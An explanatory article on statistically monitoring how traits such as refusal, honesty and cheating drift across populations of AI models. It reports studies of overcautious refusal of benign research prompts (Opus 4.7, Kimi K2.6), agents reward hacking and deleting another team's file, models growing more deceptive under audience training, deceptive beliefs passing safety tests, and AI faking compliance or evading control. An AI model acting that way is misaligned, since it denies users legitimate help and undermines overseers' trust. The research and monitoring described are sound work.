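# Population-level monitoring of trait drift across deployed and published AI models

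## Populations of AI models and how their traits change

Population-level monitoring of trait drift is the statistical study of how behaviour changes across many AI models, such as all the language models on a public download site or all the models people use in a given month. Most testing covers one model at a time. For example, a developer measures how often a new model refuses dangerous requests and publishes the figure. Such figures alone are not enough to work out whether the models in use today refuse more or less overall than those in use a year ago, because that also depends on which models people choose, copy, modify and abandon. The field takes most of its methods from survey statistics and much of its vocabulary from population genetics.

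### Hubs, lineages and APIs

A language model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called parameters, and software that uses them to turn one text into another. Some developers let anyone download the parameters, and such models are called open-weight. Others keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to the model and receive an answer. Open-weight models circulate mainly through hubs, which are public sites where people publish models for download. Hugging Face, the largest hub, says it hosts more than two million models. A small fraction of them account for most of the downloads.

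Few of those models were trained from scratch. Developers typically derive a model from an existing base model, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* distinguishes four ways of doing so. Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters added to the base model. Merging combines the parameters of two or more models. Quantization stores the parameters with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A base model and all its direct and indirect derivatives form a lineage.

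*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs model lineages from the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One lineage starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. IBM's model has eighteen direct derivatives, of which five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have derivatives of their own.

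*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a model tree as having one pretrained root, exactly one parent for every other model, and no missing members. Real hubs are messier, because merged models have several parents and many developers never fill in the field that names the base model. Descent is also an unreliable guide to behaviour, so finding out how a model behaves requires testing it. As the newsletter writer manlius points out, models with a common ancestor can behave differently after further training, and unrelated models can end up with similar abilities.

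### Traits, populations and trait drift

A trait is any measurable property of a model, such as the share of harmful requests it refuses, how often it deceives its user, or how well it writes code. A population is a set of models at a given time, together with a rule for how much each one counts. The rule determines whether the population represents the models available on a hub, with each counted once, or the models people encounter, with each counted in proportion to its use.

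Trait drift is any change over time in a trait's distribution across a population, whatever the cause. The distribution can change even if the average doesn't. For example, the average refusal rate for harmful requests is 70% if every model refuses 70% of them, and also if half the models refuse 90% and half refuse 50%. But a person looking for a compliant model can find one that refuses only 50% in the mixed population.

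### Files stay fixed and services do not

A checkpoint, meaning a saved copy of a model's parameters, does not change after somebody downloads it. So a population of checkpoints on a hub can change only when new models enter, old ones disappear, or people shift their use from some models to others.

Each model on Hugging Face is stored in a repository, and the owner can replace the model file without changing the repository's name. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found changes to parameter files in about 33% of 52,227 repositories. But Hugging Face keeps a history of every saved change, so a surveyor can record the exact version and treat a replacement file as a new entry.

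The provider of a model behind an API can change the model, or the systems around it, while customers keep using the same model name. Some providers announce such changes. On 8 October 2026 Google began routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash to a newer model, gemini-3.8-flash. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the parameters behind each model ID stay fixed, but adds that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic can change, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. Safety classifiers screen for harmful content, so changes to them matter to anyone measuring refusals. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a proposal for how customers should manage such updates, lists new refusals of previously supported requests among the possible effects.

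Other changes happen without notice. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far xAI's Grok 4 validated a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On the web version, the mean score rose from 33 to 71 within two weeks in autumn 2025, with no documented version change. Through the API, the score for nominally the same model stayed at 25.

Open-weight models can also change once a company serves them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 API endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. This is weak evidence that open-weight models change more often than closed ones, because companies that mainly host open-weight models supplied roughly four fifths of the endpoints. The changes are also unconfirmed. When the researchers asked providers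 about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details, though one of the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Still, someone who downloads a model may well be measuring something different from someone who calls it through an API.

### One ten-point fall, three causes

Suppose that people use only two kinds of model. Strict models refuse 90% of harmful requests and lenient models refuse 50%. Three quarters of all use goes to strict models, so the refusal rate of the population, weighted by use, is

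$$0.75 \times 90\% + 0.25 \times 50\% = 80\%.$$

A year later, use has split evenly between the two kinds, and the rate is

$$0.50 \times 90\% + 0.50 \times 50\% = 70\%.$$

The population's refusal rate has fallen by ten percentage points, although every model behaves as before. An auditor who retested each model would find no change. A surveyor who counted each model once would also miss the fall. If the hub holds equal numbers of strict and lenient models, that method gives a refusal rate of 70% in both years.

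New derivatives can cause the same fall. If use stays split 75/25 but users of each kind of model move to derivatives that refuse ten percentage points less often than their parents (80% instead of 90%, and 40% instead of 50%), the population rate is again 70%. The parents are still on the hub, unchanged. Laufer and colleagues documented a directional change between parents and derivatives, though in licences rather than behaviour. Parent and derivative had different licences in about 15% of 320,065 pairs, and the changes were mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. When the twenty most common licences were placed in a single order, 84% of the changes went in the same direction along it, compared with about half if switching were random.

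A change in the test can also shift the population figure, even if the models and their use stay the same. Surveys of refusal often rely on a judge model, which labels each answer as refusal or compliance. Suppose the surveyors adopt a newer judge that counts one refusal in eight as compliance, perhaps because the answer declines and then offers some general information. Strict models now score 78.75%, lenient ones score 43.75%, and the population figure is again 70%. Laufer and colleagues warn of a similar hazard in hub records. When Hugging Face changes the fields on its pages, developers report different things, so the data can shift even though the models have not.

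| What happened | Strict models' score | Lenient models' score | Split of use | Population rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 50% | 75/25 | 80% |
| Use moved towards lenient models | 90% | 50% | 50/50 | 70% |
| Derivatives refuse less than their parents | 80% | 40% | 75/25 | 70% |
| Surveyors changed the judge model | 78.75% | 43.75% | 75/25 | 70% |

The population rate alone can't distinguish these cases. Separate scores for each kind would reveal the shift in use, because they would stay at 90% and 50%. Retesting old files would reveal the new judge. If a file scored 90% last year and scores 78.75% now under the same settings, the difference probably comes from the test. This check works only because the files are fixed. When an API model's score falls, the cause could be a change in the test or in the model.

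### Samples, standard errors and p-values

No surveyor can put every harmful request to every model. Surveyors test a sample, a subset that stands in for the whole, and accept that another sample would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error measures how much such estimates typically vary from sample to sample. For a rate $p$ that a surveyor estimates from $n$ independent answers, it is

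$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A survey might send 400 harmful requests, each to a model drawn anew with probability proportional to its usage. If the true rate is 80%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 400} = 0.02$, or two percentage points, and about 95% of such surveys would give an estimate between 76% and 84%.

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had really changed. One way to compute it is to pool the answers from both years, shuffle them into two groups of the original sizes, record the gap between the groups, and repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the gap is at least as large as the real one. Chauvin and colleagues use this type of test on API endpoints. If 400 answers a year gave 80% and then 70%, the p-value would be about 0.0015. With 100 answers a year, the same two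 rates would give about 0.14, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one comparison in seven. That large p-value would not be evidence of stability, since a small sample often misses a real change. People also often misread a p-value as the probability that nothing has changed.

All of this assumes that the answers are independent. Suppose the surveyor draws only ten models and puts forty requests to each. There are still 400 answers, but if the sample happens to include four lenient models instead of the typical two or three, 160 of the answers come from lenient models. The standard error rises from two points to nearly six, and a ten-point fall between two such surveys could easily occur by chance.

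In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) found that the evidence for a change in one of GPT-4.1's biases depended on whether model calls or founder names were treated as the sample. In September 2025 and again in September 2026, Facchini had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 play a venture investor, using the same model identifier and prompts in both rounds and varying only the name, pronouns and university of the startup's founder. The model's preference for founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested. With the 5,400 calls per round as the sample, the p-value for that change was 0.029, after a correction for testing nine effects at once. With the 36 founder names as the sample, it was 0.585. At the level of names, only a joint test of all nine effects showed a change, with a p-value of 0.005.

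### One product, a whole population, and luck

Facchini's comparison tests whether a single product, GPT-4.1, still behaves as it did. Much of the published work on drift also follows one product over time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several examples, including a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

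A trait's rate across a population can change differently from the trait in any single product. In the example above, the population rate fell by ten points although no product changed. If a model has 1% of all use, even a complete reversal of its behaviour moves the population rate by at most one point. Facchini also audited models from four other providers and found the preference for elite universities in all sixteen runs, which suggests that the trait is widely shared. But these were a handful of well-known models, most of them chosen for wide use and for their makers' region, so the results can't be used to compute a population rate.

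Geneticists use "drift" only for change due to chance. In a finite population, some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others, and their traits spread whether or not those traits are useful. Trait drift is broader and includes change from any cause. Chance drift is the part of it that matches the geneticists' sense, and it comes from random differences in which models people copy or use. Laufer and colleagues use "drift" in nearly the opposite way, for changes between parent and derivative models that run mostly in one direction.

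Suppose twenty developers each choose a model for a new product, and each has a 75% chance of choosing a strict one, for reasons unrelated to refusal. On average, fifteen will choose a strict model. The standard deviation is about two, so thirteen or seventeen would not be unusual. If the twenty products get equal use, chance drift could easily bring their combined refusal rate to 76% or 84%.

A bigger survey does not remove this kind of luck. Testing all twenty products exhaustively would still give 76%, because 76% would be the true rate. A small p-value can therefore show that a population has changed without showing whether anything other than chance caused the change. The usual suspected cause is selection, which is change that arises because people copy, use or keep models with some traits more than others. Evidence for selection requires a change larger or more consistent than chance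 drift would produce.

Chance can also have lasting effects on a population. In population genetics, a founder effect occurs when a whole population inherits the particular traits of its few founders. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) applies the idea to models on Hugging Face. If one base model becomes popular by chance, thousands of derivatives may start out with its refusal rate.

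## The argument that selection changes AI models without anyone intending it

Selection could make a whole population of models less honest, or less likely to refuse, even though nobody wants that. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Models differ in their traits.
2. Derivatives tend to resemble the models they come from.
3. People copy, use and keep some models more than others.
4. The more successful models differ, on average, from the less successful ones in some safety-relevant trait.
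5. Nobody corrects the result.

If all five premises hold, the population's average for that trait changes. This follows by arithmetic, which the Price equation from evolutionary theory expresses exactly, so the dispute is over whether the premises are true.

The biologist Richard Lewontin proposed the premises about variation, resemblance and unequal success as the conditions for natural selection. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies them to AI and concludes that competition between companies and between militaries will favour AI agents that deceive people and seek power. Part of its reasoning is that a model can attract users by being useful or by only appearing useful, for instance by telling people what they expect to hear.

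Variation and unequal success are the easiest premises to accept. The concentration of downloads on Hugging Face is evidence of unequal success. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes evidence of variation from an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which populations of language-model agents played a cooperation game over several generations. Claude agents cooperated around 80–90% of the time throughout, GPT-4 agents started near 70% and declined, and Gemini agents often stayed below 60%. The best objection is that many products may soon run on a few similar models, which would leave little variation for selection to act on.

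A shift in use can change a population's traits without any inheritance, as in the example of strict and lenient models. But shifts in use alone cannot take that population's refusal rate below the lenient models' 50%. The rate can keep falling if developers build new models from the lenient ones and some of the new models refuse even less.

### What "unintended" means

A change in a trait is unintended if selection causes it and the people doing the choosing were not choosing for that trait. Suppose agreeable assistants correct a user's false belief 60% of the time and blunt ones do so 80% of the time. With use split evenly, the population rate is 70%. People enjoy the agreeable assistants more, and a year later these have 80% of all use. The rate is now

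$$0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 80\% = 64\%.$$

Users chose models for pleasant conversation and got less honesty as a side effect. Similarly, if they chose models for speed, and the fast models were fast because they checked less, users would also end up with less checking.

By contrast, someone who downloads a model with its refusal behaviour removed, to get answers that other models withhold, has chosen that trait. Darwin similarly distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders aim for a trait, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without planning to.

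### Developers design their models

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich use Darwin's distinction to make the best case against Hendrycks, arguing that AI models are domesticated. Engineers foresee some effects of their changes, make large leaps instead of small random variations, and take ideas from unrelated lineages. Above all, people decide which models get a successor. Dog breeding also satisfies Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals. Hendrycks can't infer selfishness from those conditions alone, because the inference works only for blind selection. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry still calls Darwinian selection "a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures", so his disagreement with Hendrycks is about whether AI development resembles it.

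This objection to Hendrycks's conclusion seems right, but it weakens the five premises much less. Developers can only steer the traits they measure and care about. Hendrycks replies that competition constrains even those choices, because developers often select what keeps them in business, which may not be what they would prefer. Boudry and Friederich themselves grant that competition between companies can produce outcomes that no company intended, and they warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe".

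Evolutionary theory still applies when people design models deliberately. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) treats selection among existing variants as Darwinian and the inheritance of learned improvements as Lamarckian, and applies both ideas to AI.

### Models do not copy themselves

Hendrycks argues that selection requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones, however the resemblance comes about. By this account, selection can act on language models even though a model on a hub has no offspring unless somebody makes a derivative. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues distinguish selection from training. They compare training a single model to the development of one organism, while selection in the evolutionary sense comes from the choices of developers, consumers and regulators, which affect which models people use, copy or ban. They consider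 training the most salient pressure on today's most powerful systems, and say only that replacement after deployment could become more relevant.

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, gives the most exact conditions for Darwinian change among model lineages:

- Descendants inherit substantial structure from their parents, such as parameters, architecture or training data.
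- Lineages vary, through inherited modifications, in which states of the world they tell apart.
- The more successful a lineage is in deployment, the likelier people are to copy it, keep it or build on it.
- Success depends on how the whole model performs across the relevant tasks.

Using the equations of population genetics requires three further conditions. A model's success must not depend on how common its rivals are, developers must choose parent models in proportion to their success, and the tasks must stay roughly the same during the period studied. Real markets probably violate the first condition whenever people pick a model because everyone else uses it. Dalla Riva doesn't claim that the commercial market meets these conditions, and finds them more plausible in controlled populations of tiny models.

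In one such population, each model inherited the share of bracket-containing code in its training text. Models that predicted valid code better than code with scrambled brackets were more likely to become parents. Over 25 generations, the average share rose from 0.47 to 0.89. Selection among trained models therefore works when an experimenter builds in Lewontin's conditions, and here it also made the models better at their task. Meeting those conditions does not by itself imply that safety will get worse, because the direction of change depends on which traits accompany success.

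### Choosing for cost and losing accuracy

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing unintended selection. Each market had twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

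In one market, agents paid one unit for every token (roughly, a word fragment) they wrote. The average agent initially used 309 tokens per problem, so it lost about 209 units a round and at that rate would have gone bankrupt in the fifth. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. Nobody told the agents the rules or gave them feedback.

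Average token use fell to 160, and accuracy dropped from 37% to 10%. The market did not reward accuracy, since wrong answers earned as much as right ones. Accuracy fell because agents that wrote less got more sums wrong. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82.

Rewriting a prompt can change behaviour even without selection, so Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy in that condition rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting prompts, if anything, increased accuracy. Selection in the token market more than offset any such increase. In the other market, where tokens were free but agents paid fines for wrong answers, accuracy reached 94%.

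This is strong evidence that the mechanism can work. It is weaker evidence about hubs, because the agents inherited prompts rather than parameters, and the researchers picked two traits they already knew were linked. The result also concerns arithmetic accuracy rather than honesty.

### Pleasing an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked at honesty more directly. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained the models on the versions the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons. The judge model, GPT-4o, labelled harmful content.

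These are the shares of texts that the judge flagged before and after training with text feedback:

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in election statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populism in election statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
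| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, and the simpler training method produced the same pattern. The headline 188.6% increase in disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from Llama models that El and Zou trained differently.

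The link between dishonesty and success is looser than the paper's title suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won only about 50.5% of contests against the original model's, which is no real improvement. Llama's social media posts won more often while containing less disinformation. When human participants compared sales pitches from the original Llama and the version trained with text feedback, they preferred the trained version's in 520 of 925 cases. Yet its misrepresentation rate had risen by only about one pitch in 300, so the extra falsehoods can hardly explain the preference. People probably liked something else about the pitches, and the slight increase in dishonesty was a side effect.

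El and Zou's experiment concerns training, not selection among models. It also compares trained models with untrained ones, so some of the rise may come from the extra training rather than the audience's taste. The results also bear on inheritance, because whichever model had the higher rate of a behaviour before training also had the higher rate afterwards, for all five behaviours and both training methods. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the derivatives kept some of the difference between their parents.

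### A trait with no effect on success

A surveyor might track a trait that does not affect whether people use a model. For example, someone who uses a model to summarise invoices may never care whether it refuses to explain how to build a weapon. If the trait is also unrelated to anything people do choose for, selection has no systematic effect on it, and it changes only through copying and chance drift.

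However, a trait can spread without contributing to success. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's stricter version of Lewontin's conditions, which requires that the trait vary with success partly because it causes success. Accuracy in the token market did not meet that causal requirement, yet it still collapsed. Founder effects can also spread a trait. In eight of the ten token market runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder, so any heritable quirk of that founder's prompt could have spread with it. Founder effects make the fourth premise easier to satisfy but harder to interpret, since a correlation between honesty and popularity may reflect the history of one or two lineages.

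### Buyers and regulators also choose for safety

Companies don't want assistants that lie to their customers, and developers try to remove deceptive models. So there is also selection for safety, and it may be the stronger force. The usual reply is that people can select only for the safety they can detect.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) explores that reply in a simulation. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for how well it scores on a safety test and another for how much good or harm it does. A deceptive belief scores well but does harm. Models with better test scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation.

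In the simplest version, offspring are exact copies. If test score and real value are unrelated, a quarter of all beliefs should be deceptive at the start. By the end, the average share had risen to about 35%, because the test removed low-scoring beliefs whether they were harmful or not. With a perfect test, the share fell to zero. Selecting more aggressively on test scores barely changed the final population.

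A more elaborate version draws beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. Only 10% of beliefs were drawn from the deceptive cluster, but the final deceptive share was 32%. Comparing these figures exaggerates the rise, because the final share includes every harmful belief with a good score, even those from the neutral cluster, whose average value started barely above zero.

Eicher then tried some remedies. Improving the test's accuracy over time cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered the models' scores. Rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs reduced the population's real value. Combining both remedies with random mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised real value, with no detectable loss in scores. These results assume that beliefs are independent and that a single test decides success, so they can't be used to estimate the size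 of the effect in real models.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reach a more hopeful result under different assumptions. In their mathematical model, an AI lineage uses up resources by helping humans, but humans can choose to restore helpful systems after a shared failure. Selection can then favour helpfulness if humans identify the helpful systems accurately enough and the systems still depend on human support. However, accurate identification takes effort and everyone shares the benefit, so people may stop making that effort. Penalties help only when they are strong enough to make unhelpful behaviour disadvantageous but not so strong that AI systems gain more from faking compliance or evading control than from complying.

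In both models, whether buyers' and regulators' preferences are strong enough depends on how accurately people can tell safe AI models from ones that only look safe. Neither model shows whether those preferences are strong enough today.

### Which premises monitoring could test

Variation is the simplest premise to test, because a surveyor can give many models the same test and look at the spread of results. To test inheritance, the surveyor compares derivatives with their parents and with unrelated models. If derivatives resembled their parents no more than they resembled unrelated models, selection could still shift use between existing models, but its effects would not build up over generations.

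Records of downloads, use and which models were built from which show that some models succeed more than others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that researchers can measure the intensity of selection, meaning how quickly successful behaviour spreads, though the result usually applies only to one population and domain. Researchers can also measure the link between a trait and success, which is the premise that most needs data. A survey could find that honest models gain users faster, which would mean that selection is improving the population.

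Repeated surveys can show whether a shift persists or reverses, but a reversal may come from deliberate correction or from a change in fashion. It is even harder to tell from surveys whether anyone intended the shift. Honesty could fall by the same amount on two hubs, on one because users wanted flattering answers and on the other because they wanted cheap ones. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to ask the users, or vary price and honesty separately and observe what they choose.

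## Measuring refusal, deception and capability across many models

A surveyor can tell whether popular models are less honest than unpopular ones, or whether derivatives resemble their parent models, only if scores mean the same thing for every model. Producing such scores is manageable for a handful of well-known chatbots but much harder for thousands of models whose abilities range from barely coherent to expert.

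### Metadata and behaviour

Some traits, such as a model's parameter count, release date and licence, appear in the metadata its developer publishes. Entries can be missing or wrong, but a surveyor can collect them for a whole hub without running any models. To measure refusal, deception or coding skill, the surveyor has to run each model and score its answers.

A model's metadata can help predict its behaviour. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, put 72 models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. On average, a judge model found ethical violations in 54.4% of responses. The median rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. Among open-weight models, size and release date were the main predictors of this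 rate. But fourteen models fine-tuned for medicine were not significantly safer overall than their general-purpose counterparts.

### The same prompts, scoring and meaning

The choice of prompts can reverse the direction of an apparent trend. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models on four public sets of prompts. Between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.6% to 8.6% on ToxiGen, which concerns demographic groups, but fell from 10.4% to 3.7% on OR-Bench, which consists mostly of harmless requests that look dangerous.

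A model's measured refusal rate also depends on the scoring rule. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sorted answers to requests for help with risky protein research into five categories, from full compliance to no usable response. GPT-5.4 Mini refused outright 27.2% of the time and deflected or changed the task another 14.9% of the time, so its refusal rate is 27% or 42%, depending on whether deflections count.

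A score should also mean the same thing at every level of ability. If a weak model responds to a request for a dangerous protein with nonsense, nobody gets dangerous help, but the model hasn't refused. If people replace such models with more capable ones that are equally willing to help, harmful answers will become more common, and a surveyor might wrongly conclude that models have become less inclined to refuse. One safeguard is to give each model a harmless task of similar difficulty. If it fails that too, its failure on the harmful task is weak evidence that it is safe.

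### Willingness to refuse and ability to discriminate

A model that refuses everything will refuse every harmful request, so surveyors need to measure refusals of harmless requests as well. Al Hasan and Biswas measured two kinds of error on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
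| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata did badly on both needless refusals and harmful answers, while Qwen did well on both. Across the 21 models, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.03, so a model's rate of needless refusals did not predict its rate of harmful answers. With so few models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.45 to 0.4. According to Weidener and colleagues, the original OR-Bench study of 32 models did find that safer models tended to refuse more harmless requests.

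Signal detection theory can separate a model's willingness to refuse from its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It assumes that each request has some level of apparent danger, and that the model refuses when that level exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests seem more dangerous on average, but their distribution overlaps with that of harmless requests. Discriminability, $d'$, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A lower $c$ means a greater willingness to refuse any request, which is a form of response bias.

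If $H$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $F$ is the share of harmless ones it refuses, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The formulas assume that both distributions are normal and equally wide.

For example, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has a $d'$ of 2.56 and a $c$ of 0. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and 31% of harmless ones has almost the same $d'$, 2.55, but a $c$ of −0.78. The second model refuses more harmful requests only because it is more likely to refuse any request.

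Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied these formulas to 13 models. They varied the system prompt's priority, such as answering directly or refusing harmful requests, and how precisely the prompt stated it. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt prioritized refusal than when it prioritized answering. The average $c$ was 0.30 with refusal prompts and 0.55 with answering prompts. The prompt's priority had a smaller and less consistent effect on $d'$.

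More precise instructions lowered the average $c$ from 0.51 to 0.36, while $d'$ stayed close to 2.4. At that $d'$, this shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 76% to 80%, and of harmless ones from about 4% to 6%. A population's refusal rate could therefore rise simply because companies write stricter system prompts, which is one reason to hold the serving configuration fixed in a survey.

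The results for the three frontier models are rough, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested each on only 28–30 requests. The automated labels also matched a human checker's on only 68.6% of the 105 responses checked from those models. But the main finding also held for the ten open-weight models, which received 850 requests each.

### Three versions of Claude Opus

RefusalBench uses matched prompts to control for the type of task. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts, with the same task but a different target for each prompt in a set. The benign prompt concerns an ordinary human protein, the borderline prompt a protein from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use prompt a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. Dual-use research could serve both good and harmful ends. In May 2026 they gave each prompt to 19 models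 five times.

Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate, refusing 95.3% of dual-use prompts but also 91.5% of benign ones. Grok 4.20 refused 46.3% of prompts overall but separated the two categories much better, refusing 81.7% of dual-use prompts and 3.0% of benign ones. Weidener and colleagues measure this separation with Youden's $J$, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign prompts. Grok scored 0.787 and Kimi 0.038.

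They also compared three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts refused | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline prompts refused | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use prompts refused | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Youden's $J$ | 0.671 | 0.667 | 0.234 |

The overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9% with Opus 4.7, mostly because the model refused more legitimate research. Of the 23 prompts it newly refused, 21 were benign, and it accepted none that had previously been refused. A surveyor who looked only at the overall rate might have concluded that Opus 4.7 was safer.

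Weidener and colleagues describe the fall in $J$ as a loss of discrimination, but a change in willingness alone could explain it. Suppose Opus 4.6 answers one dual-use prompt in 500, which 235 trials could easily miss. Its $d'$ would then be about 3.3. If the threshold dropped until the model refused 76.6% of benign prompts, with $d'$ unchanged, it would answer fewer than one dual-use prompt in 30,000. The measured refusal rate on dual-use prompts would again be 100%, and $J$ would fall just as it did. To find out whether discriminability changed, researchers would need harmful prompts that Opus sometimes answers.

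$J$ also depends on which requests a model should refuse. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so refusing them isn't obviously correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17% of them, but 96% of a separate set of 15 explicitly harmful prompts. Using the harmful prompts instead raises the model's $J$ from 0.132 to 0.922.

These scores are also best read as traits of the service that customers use, which may differ from those of the models themselves. The stated reason for nearly all the Claude refusals was safety policy, and Weidener and colleagues suspect that filters in Anthropic's service may have produced some of them.

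### A test at its floor

In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models about 200 books that people had tried to remove from American schools or libraries, and about 200 comparable books with no such history. The models refused in 30 of 40,800 responses (0.07%).

This finding is useful for understanding those models, but it makes the refusal rate on these prompts nearly useless for detecting a decline, because the rate could fall by at most 0.07 percentage points even if the models became much more compliant. The test is at its floor, just as the dual-use prompts were at their ceiling with Opus. It could still detect a large rise in refusals.

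The rate of content warnings in the same responses, however, could either rise or fall. Depending on the model, warnings appeared in 38–52% of responses about restricted books, 8–15 points more than for the other books. A surveyor could track that gap over time, or add requests that some current models refuse and others answer.

### Cheating and deception

It is hard to tell from a false statement alone whether a model is deceptive or mistaken. Many researchers therefore measure cheating, which often leaves evidence in an agent's commands and files. An agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it gets credit for a task in a way that defeats the task's purpose or breaks its rules.

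The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 and uses it to publish results from 17 tests. The company keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the cheating test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

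GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gray Swan has cheating results for only 20 prominent models, too few to estimate the cheating rate across a whole model hub.

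Cheating rates from different audits are rarely comparable. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) lists two earlier audits of agents on cybersecurity tasks, one of which found cheating in 0.3% of logs and the other in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis audited 22 models on 23 tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. The first rate is a share of all logs while the other two are shares of successful runs, and the audits also used different models and methods, so the rise from 0.3% to 37.1% doesn't establish that cheating became more common.

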